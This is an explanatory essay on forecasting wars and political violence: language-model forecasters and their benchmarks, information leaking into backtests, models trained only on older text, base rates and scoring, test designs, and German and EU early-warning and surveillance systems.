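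Asking the model to reflect on its answer raised the score only to about 0.30. The best version made the model name the main weakness in the evidence, such as sources that contradict each other, and then follow an instruction written for that weakness. It scored 0.379, but instructions chosen at random still gave 0.338. About 26 per cent of the best version's warnings came true, compared with an expected 21 per cent for random warnings.

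The probabilities were even less useful. Researchers usually judge probabilities by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 80 per cent for something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. After Nemkova and Indukuri statistically corrected the model's confidence, all six versions of the system scored 0.165 or 0.166. Giving every case a probability of 21 per cent would also have scored 0.166, so the model's confidence was almost no help in identifying which cases were dangerous.

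### Newer models in a new war

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five models on the first days of the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The models' training had ended before the war began. They might have remembered an earlier war, and *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what it remembers doesn't work.

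Li and colleagues picked eleven moments between 27 February and 6 March. At each one, they gave the models the latest articles from twelve news outlets, up to 480,000 characters, and asked for the probabilities of several events, with 42 questions in all. They scored each answer by how close it came to the outcome, so a forecast of 80 per cent received 0.8 if the event happened and 0.2 if it hadn't happened by the end of the study. The models averaged 0.72, while answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.5.

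The models did best on energy and the economy, averaging 0.79. When Qatar stopped producing liquefied gas, they predicted that Europe and Asia would bid against each other for the remaining supply and that poorer Asian countries would run short first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that insurers could effectively close the Strait of Hormuz by cancelling cover for ships.

The models also did well on the start of the war. On 27 February, all five gave a 75 to 90 per cent chance of American strikes on Iran. The argument from Claude and Gemini 3.1 was that the United States had gathered so large a force that it could hardly withdraw without losing credibility. This is good reasoning, but the forecasts came only one day before the war, which newspapers had been discussing for weeks.

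The models were weaker on political decisions, averaging 0.67 both on leaders' behaviour and on whether the war would spread. On average, they gave an 82 per cent probability that Iran would withdraw from its commitments not to develop nuclear weapons, but it had not done so when the study ended. Gemini estimated a 65 per cent chance that Britain would join the war directly, partly because opposition politicians were loudly demanding it. Claude estimated 18 per cent, giving more weight to the absence of British warships in the Gulf.

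Some of the probabilities are also hard to reconcile. GPT-5.4 gave a 75 per cent chance of American strikes and a 60 per cent chance that Washington would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. The second question asked whether Washington "could" do this, which may explain some of the mismatch. But the researchers asked every question separately, so a model could not use its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent.

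The average score of 0.72 is hard to judge without knowing how often the events happened. If three quarters of them did, a forecaster who answered 90 per cent every time would have scored 0.70. Li and colleagues treat the scores as secondary to the models' reasoning.

At least one answer also used information from after the forecast date. Asked on 28 February whether Iran would retaliate, Claude said that Iran had already struck American bases and that Mojtaba Khamenei had become supreme leader, although the study's timeline dates his succession to 3 March. Claude put the chance of retaliation at 95 per cent, which counted as an excellent forecast. Perhaps some outlets had updated their articles after publication, and the researchers collected the later versions.

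### Live tests against expert forecasters

Asking only about events that have not happened yet avoids this problem. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a continuing test of this kind, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. About half the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, where people bet on or estimate the chance of an event. The others come from Wikipedia, ACLED, and databases of share prices and economic statistics.

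The ACLED questions ask whether the number of events of a certain type, such as riots, in a country will exceed a threshold over a 30-day period. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes 20 that asked whether there would be any increase over the baseline, and the answer was "yes" for five. These were the ACLED questions that its AI system had the most difficulty with. ACLED restricts automatic access to its data, so the system had to rely on web search to follow each conflict.

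In 2024 superforecasters were clearly ahead of every AI system on ForecastBench as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* later reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Seventeen entries were ahead of the superforecasters in early results on the database questions.

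One weakness of the comparison is that superforecasters last answered questions in 2024. The newest models have answered different questions, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving models with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

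Another objection is that the AI systems can see the current market price on the market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 entrants had reliably beaten that price by August. An entrant that simply repeated the price would therefore be hard to beat, so matching the superforecasters on these questions is weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids both problems by giving people and AI systems (bots) the same new questions and hiding the people's forecasts from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, its ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 20 points per question on its scale. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer, both too small to rule out chance. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a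 table in which bots were first, fourth and fifth in a separate Metaculus competition on 20 August. The best AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about the coming weeks and months.

These systems work very differently from a model given only a country's name. Metaculus gives its own bots a summary of recent news and prompts them to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the event might or might not happen. It also reminds them that the world usually changes slowly. Even so, none of these bots reached the top ten in spring 2026. The winner ran several searches in parallel and combined the results of repeated forecasts.

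The live tests give less clear evidence about forecasting war. Metaculus's questions range from Tesla's sales to elections. The institute's July ranking combines the ACLED questions with questions on share prices and economic statistics, so an entrant could rank highly on these database questions and still be mediocre at forecasting riots. No published test appears to compare the 2026 systems with VIEWS or conflictforecast.org on the same countries and months.

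### What a language model adds

Language models contribute most clearly by reading large amounts of text. Li and colleagues had collected 1,787 articles by 6 March 2026, and for every question each model could read a long selection of them and give reasons for and against. An analyst can check those reasons, whereas a regression forecast comes with no account of recent negotiations or a minister's resignation.

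A good explanation doesn't guarantee that the probability given with it is right. Claude wrote that Iran was unlikely to leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty formally, because the diplomatic consequences would be too severe. Yet it gave a probability of 66 per cent on the question about non-proliferation commitments, perhaps because the estimate also covered lesser breaches. Someone who read only the explanation would have expected a much lower probability.

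Whether a language model adds a useful probability depends on the set-up. A model working from memory alone adds almost nothing, because it can't tell one month from the next. Llama 3.3 added no more when it was given a full file of statistics. Current systems with good search do well against professionals, so they probably give useful probabilities for many political questions a few weeks or months ahead. That they can do the same for new wars in peaceful countries is still a guess. Between 20 and 25 per cent of the cases in Nemkova's tests and in the sample of ACLED questions turned out "yes", whereas violence breaks out in about 0.2 per cent of months after ten quiet years. For such countries, a ministry needs a system that can tell a risk of 0.2 per cent from one of 2 per cent, and none of these tests measures that.

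A ministry also needs to know what would happen if it acted. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the open problems, even though AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. A system might correctly estimate the risk of fighting at 10 per cent without being able to predict whether sending a mediator would reduce it to 5 per cent.

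None of these tests gave the models novels, plays or schoolbooks to read, although a system that can search the web could find information on banned authors as easily as on troop movements.

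## How a claim of early warning can be tested

Suppose that two of 170 countries see an onset of political violence in an average year, and that a system catches 80 per cent of onsets and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the countries that stay calm. On average, it would give 1.6 correct warnings a year and 16.8 false ones among the 168 calm countries. The supplier could truthfully advertise the 80 and 10 per cent figures, even though only about 9 per cent of the system's warnings would come true.

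### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the precision of any warning system from three numbers:

precision = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Here r is recall, f is the share of calm cases that the system wrongly flags, and b is the base rate. In the example, r is 0.8, f is 0.1 and b is 2 ÷ 170, or about 1.2 per cent. The table keeps r and f the same and changes only the event.

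| Event | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Killing resumes in a given month after ten quiet years | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Onset within a year, as in the example | 1.2% | 9% |
| Onset within five years, if ten different countries have one | 5.9% | 33% |
| An international crisis becomes a full-scale war | 17% | 62% |
| A country has at least one conflict death in a year | 40% | 84% |

The last base rate comes from Iacus and colleagues, who found that 77 countries had at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. A supplier who promises that 84 per cent of its warnings will come true may therefore be no more skilful than one who promises 9 per cent. The ministry has to ask what event the system forecasts and how many of the countries were already at war.

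For half of the yearly warnings in the example to come true, the system could flag no more than about 1 per cent of calm countries. Warnings that come true 9 per cent of the time can still be useful. A flagged country is seven times as likely as the average one to see an onset, and on the rough costs that Mueller and Rauh assumed, intervening was worthwhile at a risk of about 4 per cent. A list of 18 countries is fine for deciding where diplomats should give more attention, but too long for anything expensive. Warnings about individual people would be right far less often, because very few people ever attack anyone.

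### How tests on past wars go wrong

The formula needs f, the share of calm countries that the method flags, and nobody can estimate that from wars alone. Project Cassandra's studies of Kosovo and Boko Haram could at best show that the method detects onsets. If it would also have flagged half of all calm countries, its precision would be about 2 per cent. Winter included peaceful crises in his nine pairs, but he knew how each crisis had ended when he chose it.

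Choosing the books after the violence causes a similar problem. Suppose one novel in a hundred shows neighbours turning on one another, whether or not any violence follows. A country that publishes 200 novels a year will have published ten such books in any five-year period, and a scholar looking back after a war breaks out will find them. The scholar would also have found ten in a peaceful country that published as many novels, but had no reason to look there.

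Search tools make this worse because they rank old documents using later knowledge. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched the web for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the Covid-19 pandemic began. A search today for Yugoslav novels of the 1980s will probably put first the ones that the wars of the 1990s made interesting.

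Researchers can also fool themselves by trying many indicators and reporting only the ones that worked. Testing four themes at five lead times makes twenty tests. If none of the themes is connected with war and the tests are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one test will pass the usual 5 per cent threshold (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Finally, the texts available to researchers can change. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, collected about 3.1 billion words of Polish printed between 1800 and 1918. He left out the Polish National Library's newspapers, the best of the period, because their text was not accessible on the library's website in the summer of 2026. By November it was open to anyone. A researcher who had gathered some decades in the summer and the rest in November could have mistaken a change in the library's website for a change in Polish society.

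### When the forecaster already knows the ending

Testing language models on past events raises a further problem called leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model. This information can come through the questions, the search engine or the model's own training.

Test questions can give away their answers. One test that Paleka and colleagues examined used only questions that had been settled by January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could have been settled by then only if the answer was yes, so a forecaster needed no knowledge of Sudan to get it right. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in the set had this flaw. Another team wrote questions from later news reports, and even simple classifiers got more than 80 per cent of the yes-or-no answers right by using shortcuts in the questions.

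Searches limited by date can still return later information because websites update old pages without changing the date. A search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese atomic bomb survivors' organisation. The committee announced that prize in October.

The model's training data may also extend past the date its developer states. GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff and reported no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers' prompt said its cutoff was in November, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. That might have been a lucky guess, since newspapers were discussing the visit in October. Paleka and colleagues still advise leaving a gap of a few months after the stated date, or using only events from after the model's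 release.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events only partly works. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested this with nine models and 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. The models did much better on questions settled before their training ended than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48 per cent of that gap. For politics and geopolitics, the subjects closest to war, it closed only 33 per cent, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

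The later questions might just have been harder, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered most or all of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both models, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

Reading the models' reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. When models trained for step-by-step reasoning were told to ignore later events, 98.8 per cent of their explanations contained no later information, yet the instruction left a larger gap for them than for the other models. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes a stricter method, which splits a forecast's reasoning into separate claims and keeps only those that could have been known at the time of the forecast. This should remove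 open references to later events, but it's harder to see how it could stop a model from giving extra weight to a permitted fact because it remembers what followed.

A model that only scores Yugoslav novels has the same advantage, since it knows which republics went to war.

### Models that have read nothing after a set date

The cleaner solution is to train a model only on texts from before the events. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, compare modern models to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 who can't unlearn the Second World War. Their model family, Ranke-4B, has versions whose training texts end at dates between 1913 and 1946. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a larger model, TypewriterLM, on English texts from 1700 to 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used texts up to the end of 1930.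 Kocur trained small models on his Polish corpus, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies the method to Classical Chinese.

Models trained only on text from before a conflict would be most useful for books like those of the British journalist William Le Queux. In *The Great War in England in 1897*, published in 1894, France and Russia invade Britain and Germany comes to its aid. In *The Invasion of 1910*, published in 1906, the invaders are German. A modern model's training data includes accounts of the First World War, in which Britain fought Germany with France and Russia on its side, so the model may well rate the later book as a warning and the earlier one as a fantasy. A model trained only on text up to 1913 would not have that reason to favor either book.

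To use such a model fairly, researchers would draw a random sample of the novels published from 1890 to 1913 in countries that entered the war in 1914 and in countries that stayed out, such as Sweden, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The model would answer the same questions about every book. Many of these models can only continue a text and can't follow instructions, but researchers could still measure how improbable a sentence is according to the model. Luo and colleagues do this for descriptions of events, dividing the result by the description's length. If the model assigns a higher probability to "war broke out between Britain and Germany" after reading a novel, but not to "war broke out between Britain and France", the novel has pointed to a particular war.

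Keeping later information out of the training text is difficult. TypewriterLM had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, which would reveal the coming breakup of Austria-Hungary. Luo and colleagues traced this to the library catalogue, which can date a journal by its first issue. Later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 could therefore pass the filter. Talkie's training text also contained some later material, and the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

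A filter can also remove documents that belong in the collection. One of Kocur's checks looked for later years in the text and flagged a 1905 comic sketch set in 1953. He therefore required further evidence before removing such documents. A filter that relied on years alone would have removed the books that imagine a future war.

The bigger drawback is that these models understand text poorly. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while current commercial models are trained on trillions. Luo and colleagues asked its question-answering version about 576 events from before its cutoff, and it gave the right year and some correct detail for 6.2 per cent. On multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, the basic version got 43 per cent right, while a modern model about half its size got 77 per cent. Much of the old text is also badly scanned. Levine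 and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

A model at this level probably can't detect that a narrator is unreliable or that a patriotic speech is a parody, and detecting such things is the main reason to use a language model on novels. TypewriterLM's text is also narrow, since almost 98 per cent of it comes from Harvard Library's collections and it leans towards American publications. Kocur's largest Polish model works in the right language for at least one part of Central Europe, but it is about a twentieth of TypewriterLM's size.

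Researchers could code the texts with a strong modern model, then have a sample checked by a weaker model trained only on text from before the outcome, or by human readers who don't know the outcome. If the modern model gives higher danger scores than the checkers only for books from countries that later went to war, it is using information about the wars from its training data.

For recent wars, researchers can use models with later training cutoffs. Kocur describes ChronoGPT, a series built to test financial forecasts, with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by that year. This period also has good event data and far more onsets of war than the years just before 1914, where most of the countries that went to war entered the same world war.

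### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecast probabilities. Over ten years, the opening example yields 1,700 country-years (one country observed for one year each), with 20 onsets. The system gives 184 warnings, of which 16 are right, and misses four onsets. The table shows scores for four ways of forecasting these cases.

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
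|---|---|
| 0% for every country | 0.0118 |
| 1.2%, the base rate, for every country | 0.0116 |
| 100% for flagged countries, 0% for the rest | 0.1012 |
| 8.7% for flagged countries, 0.26% for the rest | 0.0109 |

If the ministry treats each warning as certain, the system's Brier score is almost nine times worse than that of a forecaster who always predicts no war. If the warnings are given calibrated probabilities instead, the score is 6 per cent better than that of a forecast based only on the base rate. The improvement is small, even though the system caught 16 of 20 onsets, because the Brier score changes little when events are rare.

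The same thing happens with real forecasts. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) compares two forecasting systems with a rule that predicts no change. Both systems were clearly better on most measures, but the rule stayed competitive on the Brier score because its forecasts are so cautious. The study's main measure is average precision, which is calculated by ranking all cases from riskiest to safest and averaging the precision down the list. A random ranking scores about the base rate. Testers of a warning system should report both the Brier score and average precision.

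Evaluators should also score peaceful countries separately, because in a mixed list, skill at judging current wars could hide complete failure to predict new ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are as uncertain as a coin toss and 50 about events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but guesses on the rest scores 0.125, where lower is better. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but does somewhat better on the coin tosses scores 0.10 and appears to be the better forecaster.

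A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. Officials need calibrated forecasts to weigh a risk against the drawbacks of acting, but calibration isn't enough. Paleka and colleagues use the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each of them a 1 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Suppose another forecaster gives five favourites 10 per cent each and the others 0.5 per cent each, and one of the favourites wins. That forecaster looks worse calibrated, because a fifth of the 10 per cent forecasts came true, but is far more helpful to a journalist.

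Checking calibration for wars also takes years. If the system in the example is perfectly calibrated, 16 of its 184 warnings should come true in ten years, but chance alone could easily make that number as low as nine or as high as 23.

### What the text adds

A high score for novels might still be of no use to a ministry that already has records of past violence and a news-based forecast. Countries with a recent civil war probably produce more novels about civil war, and they are also more likely to have another war. The novels would then correlate with future violence but add no information to what the ministry already has.

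Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, separate two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether a new forecast is better than the existing one. The other is whether combining them is better than using the existing one alone. They combine an existing forecast g with a new forecast f by moving part of the way from one to the other:

combined forecast = g + λ × (f − g)

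The best λ depends on whether the new forecast tends to differ from the existing one in the direction of the outcome. If d is the disagreement (f − g) and e is the existing forecast's error (g minus the outcome), the best value is −E[de] ÷ E[d²], where E is the average over all cases. The Brier score improves by E[de]² ÷ E[d²]. If the disagreements are unrelated to the errors, E[de] is zero and the new forecast adds nothing, however often it disagrees.

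Suppose a forecast based on past violence gives each of ten countries a 10 per cent risk of war, and one of them goes to war. The forecast's Brier score is 0.090. A reader of novels gives 60 per cent to three countries, including the one that goes to war, and 10 per cent to the other seven. That scores 0.095, which is worse, because lower scores are better. But combining the two forecasts, with the best weight λ of 0.47 on the reader's, lowers the three high forecasts from 60 to 33 per cent and gives a score of 0.074. The reader overestimated the risk but picked out a group that included the country that went to war. In practice researchers have to estimate λ from earlier cases, because nobody knows the best value in advance.

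Tiwari and colleagues tested whether language models can improve existing forecasts, using 4,974 settled questions from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and databases, including ACLED. Four language models answered without searching. The best model's Brier score was 25 per cent worse than that of the existing forecasts, yet adding the models' answers improved those forecasts by 3.35 per cent (95 per cent interval 1.80 to 4.90). When the models saw the existing forecast before answering, the gain fell by about half. Whoever reads the novels should therefore give a probability before seeing the statistical model's forecast.

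### Forecasting where, but not when

In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Bazzi and colleagues give the strongest warning against accepting a good score at face value. They forecast violence one year ahead in Indonesian subdistricts and Colombian municipalities, each with a few tens of thousands of people. Their records are unusually good. In Indonesia, coders went through the archives of 120 local newspapers, and in Colombia, a network of Catholic priests reported from places journalists seldom reached.

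The table gives AUCs, where guessing scores 0.5. A sharp rise means an increase of at least one standard deviation over the year before, or roughly four or five more incidents.

| Information the model used | Any violence, Indonesia | Any violence, Colombia | Sharp rise, Indonesia | Sharp rise, Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.814 | 0.851 | 0.841 | 0.798 |
| Detailed history of violence | 0.801 | 0.812 | 0.852 | 0.763 |
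| Only last year's value of the outcome | 0.687 | 0.743 | 0.527 | 0.521 |
| Only factors that don't change | 0.805 | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.768 |
| Only factors that change | 0.753 | 0.768 | 0.783 | 0.750 |

An AUC of 0.84 for sharp rises didn't show that the model could give early warning, because a model using only fixed features of each place did just as well. Fixed features such as mountains, distance from cities and the mixture of religions can't indicate that next year will be worse than this one. The first model had learned which places have sharp rises, and it gave them a high risk every year. It did especially badly at forecasting how far each place would depart from its own average.

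*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) makes a similar point, that data on structural risk factors often vary too little to help much in predicting when conflict will start. A model that reads novels could easily seem to give early warning when it has only learned to tell countries apart. Novels from Colombia differ from novels from Norway in every decade, and the model could use that difference to rank Colombia as more dangerous without detecting any change.

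Bazzi and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. The timing of violence may be mostly chance, or the records may have been too short for a model to learn the effects of a drought or a fall in coffee prices. The timing may also depend on things that are hard to measure, such as grievances or declining trust between communities. This last possibility is the best argument for reading fiction, since Wertheimer expects to find these things there. It implies that a test should check whether a country's own novels change before its violence starts.

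### A test that could fail

A fair test would begin with the researchers filing a plan in a public registry before anyone reads the novels. The plan would define the event to be forecast, for instance a UCDP onset with at least 25 deaths in a country with no such conflict in the previous ten years. It would also list the countries and set one main question, whether adding the novels improves a forecast that already uses past violence and news.

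Next, the researchers would set rules for choosing the texts. They might draw 30 novels at random from each country's national bibliography, limited to those first published in the previous three years in any local language. For 170 countries, that is 5,100 books. Works by exiles would form a separate sample, and a book that nobody could obtain would count as missing and not be replaced. Kocur's software is a useful precedent because it records every document it rejects for its content, together with the settings that applied, so when he changes a filter he can apply the new rule to the whole collection.

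Readers, whether people or models, would then score each book with a fixed codebook, without seeing its author, title or reviews. A novel set in Algiers will still reveal its country, so other readers should score each book from its title and country alone, to check whether the text adds any information beyond these.

Because it is easy to forecast where violence is likely, the researchers would also match countries. In a pilot on past cases, they would compare each country that had an onset with a few that stayed calm in the same region, with similar income, censorship and statistical risk. They would then test whether books from the countries with onsets had become more alarming beforehand. However, matching inflates precision, the share of warnings that are right. With one calm country for each onset, the opening example's system would have a precision of 89 per cent. In the real world,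 with 84 calm countries for each onset, its precision is 9 per cent. Anyone who reports a matched study therefore has to recalculate precision with the true base rate.

The pilot can only show that the method deserves a real test, which needs forecasts about the future. A model's training data can't include wars that haven't happened, so leakage would no longer be a problem. On a fixed date the researchers would write down, for every country, the probability of an onset in each of the next five years, once from the baseline alone and once with the novels. They would seal the file and publish its hash, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered a single figure. After five years they would open the file and score the forecasts.

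Forecasters already record predictions before the outcome is known, but over shorter periods. The entrants in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* submitted forecasts of battle deaths for July 2024 to June 2025 before that period began, and the organisers scored them as the figures came in. Li and colleagues likewise archived their models' answers on the Iran war while it was still going on. Novels are of interest for a lead time of five years, and nobody has published a sealed forecast that far ahead based on them.

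### How many country-years it needs

The number of onsets limits the test far more than the number of countries. To measure a recall of 80 per cent to within 15 percentage points, researchers need about 27 onsets. At two onsets a year among 170 countries, that requires some 2,300 country-years, or nearly 14 years of data on all 170. Matching each onset with four calm countries would reduce the reading from about 69,000 books to 4,000, at 30 novels per country-year, but it would still take nearly 14 years for 27 onsets to occur.

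Showing that novels improve on a baseline takes longer. Suppose that, out of every 100 onsets, adding novels catches 20 that the baseline misses and misses 5 that the baseline catches, with no extra false alarms. A ministry would value that gain. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, a test would need about 85 onsets. That is roughly 7,200 country-years, or 42 years of data on about 170 countries.

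A single five-year trial would contain about 850 country-years and ten onsets. It could expose a worthless method but could not distinguish a good method from a slightly better one. A system that flagged a tenth of all countries at random would have only a 1.3 per cent chance of catching four or more of the ten onsets. Catching only two would be little evidence that a method works.

Researchers can collect onsets faster in several ways. The yearly models that begin in 1999 would allow a fair test on about 25 past years and perhaps 50 onsets, if the models read well enough. Lowering the threshold of violence would add less serious cases. Dividing countries into regions would also add cases, but few Indonesian subdistricts have a literature of their own, so the method would work at best for larger regions or language groups.

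Even these figures are optimistic, because onsets are not independent. The protests that began in Tunisia in December 2010 spread to several countries within weeks, so a forecaster who happened to foresee the first shock would get credit for all its consequences. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing over several periods with different starting dates. A team could seal a new set of forecasts each year, so that no single upheaval would decide the result.

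### When prevention looks like a false alarm

If a ministry acts on a warning and violence doesn't break out, the warning counts as a false alarm. Bazzi and colleagues think this may be one reason why local violence is hard to forecast, since security forces may already have moved into the places they expected to be dangerous. If governments in the opening example responded to all 184 warnings over ten years and prevented a quarter of the 16 wars that the system correctly predicted, only 12 warnings would come true. Precision would fall from 8.7 to 6.5 per cent and recall from 80 to 75 per cent, even though the system had helped to prevent four wars. If governments prevented all 16, precision would be zero.

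Sealing the forecasts during a test avoids this, because nobody can act on a forecast they haven't seen. But the researchers might then be withholding a warning of mass killing. As a compromise, they could give governments the baseline forecast as usual and seal only the part that comes from the novels. The plan would set a probability above which the researchers must unseal the forecast and inform a named official, and they would score those countries separately.

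Once a system is in use, the ministry could keep a dated log of what it did after each warning. If it can afford to act in only half of the countries at similar risk, it could choose among them at random, which is at least as fair as choosing by habit and creates a proper comparison group. Counting wars would still take far too long to show whether acting on warnings works. If action cut the risk of war from 8.7 to 6.5 per cent, researchers would need about 4,700 warnings to detect the difference reliably, and a system that issues 18 a year would take more than 250 years to produce them. An evaluator would have to look at more immediate effects, such as whether a mediator's visit led to talks and whether attacks became less frequent afterwards.

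## How states use text analysis to watch and target people

Germany and the European Union already run systems that estimate which countries are likely to see violence, and police forces and intelligence services search lyrics, posts and phone calls for people who might be dangerous. Both can use much of the same software.

Suppose a foreign ministry collects ten million social media posts a week from one country, each with a date, place, language and username, and uses a language model to score every post for hostility. The national average may persuade a minister to send an envoy. Averages by province show where to send a mediator or riot police. Averages by language or religion amount to a claim about how hostile a minority is, and averages by username produce a list of people ranked by hostility. A programmer can switch between these by changing a line of code, so deleting the usernames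 before storing the posts protects people better than a promise about what the system is for. Removing names doesn't protect novelists in the same way, because a score for a book is also a score for its author.

### The arithmetic for individuals

Suppose software scans 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to people who will carry out a political attack in the coming year. If it catches 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 90 future attackers and about 100,000 other people, so roughly one flag in 1,100 will be right. For half the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only nine accounts in every million.

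Police officers could check the flagged accounts. If they kept 90 per cent of the attackers and dismissed 95 per cent of the others, 81 attackers and 5,000 innocent people would remain on the list. At ten minutes per account, the checking would take about 17,000 hours, or a year's work for ten officers, which a large force could manage. But an officer who reads the same posts as the software will often misunderstand the same jokes, so the real list would probably be longer.

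A flagged person is still about 90 times as likely as the average user to be a future attacker, which is why such lists tempt security services. But the other people on the list may lose a visa, a job or their freedom. That is more serious than a ministry wrongly flagging a country, which leads its diplomats to spend some extra time on a calm place.

### Germany's PREVIEW and its successor

Germany's Foreign Office runs a crisis warning system called PREVIEW. In *KI in der Krisenfrüherkennung*, slides for a conference on AI in government, Mangelsdorf (2020) explained that PREVIEW's machine learning models mostly forecast deaths in conflict. They use event data and structural data about countries. The government's guidelines for early warning list indicators that can be measured without reading anyone's posts, such as respect for human rights, poverty, prices, migration pressure and inequality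 between ethnic or religious groups.

Analysts combine the forecasts with maps and their own judgement, and a working group from several ministries uses the results. Mangelsdorf warned that the models don't identify causes, so a diplomat can't tell from a high forecast what to fix. He gave no accuracy figure. The unit also helped with a pilot to predict how countries would vote on a United Nations cybercrime resolution. SWP's *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the pilot's results still too vague.

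The defence ministry planned its own software to gather and sort information from large data sets and show it on a map, according to BMVg (2020), a briefing note for the ministry's spokespeople. Both ministries also fund the Center for Crisis Early Warning at the German military's university in Munich. The centre's *CCEW Symposium* (2024) quotes a 2020 judgement that conflict models "are not yet ready to serve as a basis for decision-making". Since the centre has an interest in such models, its staff probably took this judgement seriously when they quoted it.

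The Foreign Office separated PREVIEW's computing platform from the crisis forecasts, renamed it PLAIN and opened it to all 16 federal ministries (eFinance, *Facilitate risk management through generative AI on Edge environment at scale*, 2024). Mangelsdorf (2026) reported in *PLAIN 2.0* that 20 agencies were testing or using it, with about 450 registered users. Users can run language models on PLAIN, and the contractor Telekom MMS has built a prototype that analyses and summarises United Nations documents.

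D-Trust, a German security company, advertises the platform for domestic as well as foreign policy and says agencies can add their own data. According to Bundesdruckerei, the federal printing company, each agency works in a separate area with its own access controls. These controls stop one ministry from seeing another's data, but they don't limit what a ministry does with its own. The Foreign Office's applications include a visa dashboard. Its published description gives no sign that it scores applicants, and neither does anything else the platform's operators have described.

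### The European Union's list

The EU's system starts from a statistical index that covers 140 countries and uses 22 variables in six groups, including politics, security and the economy, according to the Joint Research Centre's *The Global Conflict Risk Index and EU conflict Early Warning*. The model multiplies the probability of violence by the number of people who might die, so a 10 per cent risk of a conflict that would kill 5,000 people scores the same as a 50 per cent risk of one that would kill 1,000.

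Officials then add secret material. The European Commission's *Updated toolset for EU Conflict Analysis and Conflict Early Warning* (2023) lists assessments by the EU's intelligence centre and by member states, along with ACLED's event data. Officials also consider how much influence the EU has in a country and whether EU interests are at stake. They normally skip countries they analysed in the past three years. Departments can ask for up to five more countries during the year, for instance before a risky election.

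The final list is therefore a set of priorities rather than a forecast. It may leave out a dangerous country where the EU has no influence, and a calm year in a listed country doesn't prove the officials wrong. EUISS reports that the EU doesn't publish the list, so outsiders can't check it against events. They also can't judge the quality of the intelligence used to make it.

The safeguards are mostly procedural. Several departments have to agree on the choice of country, and EU staff there help write the analysis. EEAS (2024), from the EU's diplomatic service, says staff also consult local civil society, and counts 70 reports between 2020 and 2024. The strongest protection for individuals is that each analysis covers a whole country, but EU researchers are also working on a model that forecasts up to six months ahead for regions within countries. A mediator needs to know which region is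 at risk, but so does a government that wants to send troops there, and a partner government might see the forecast.

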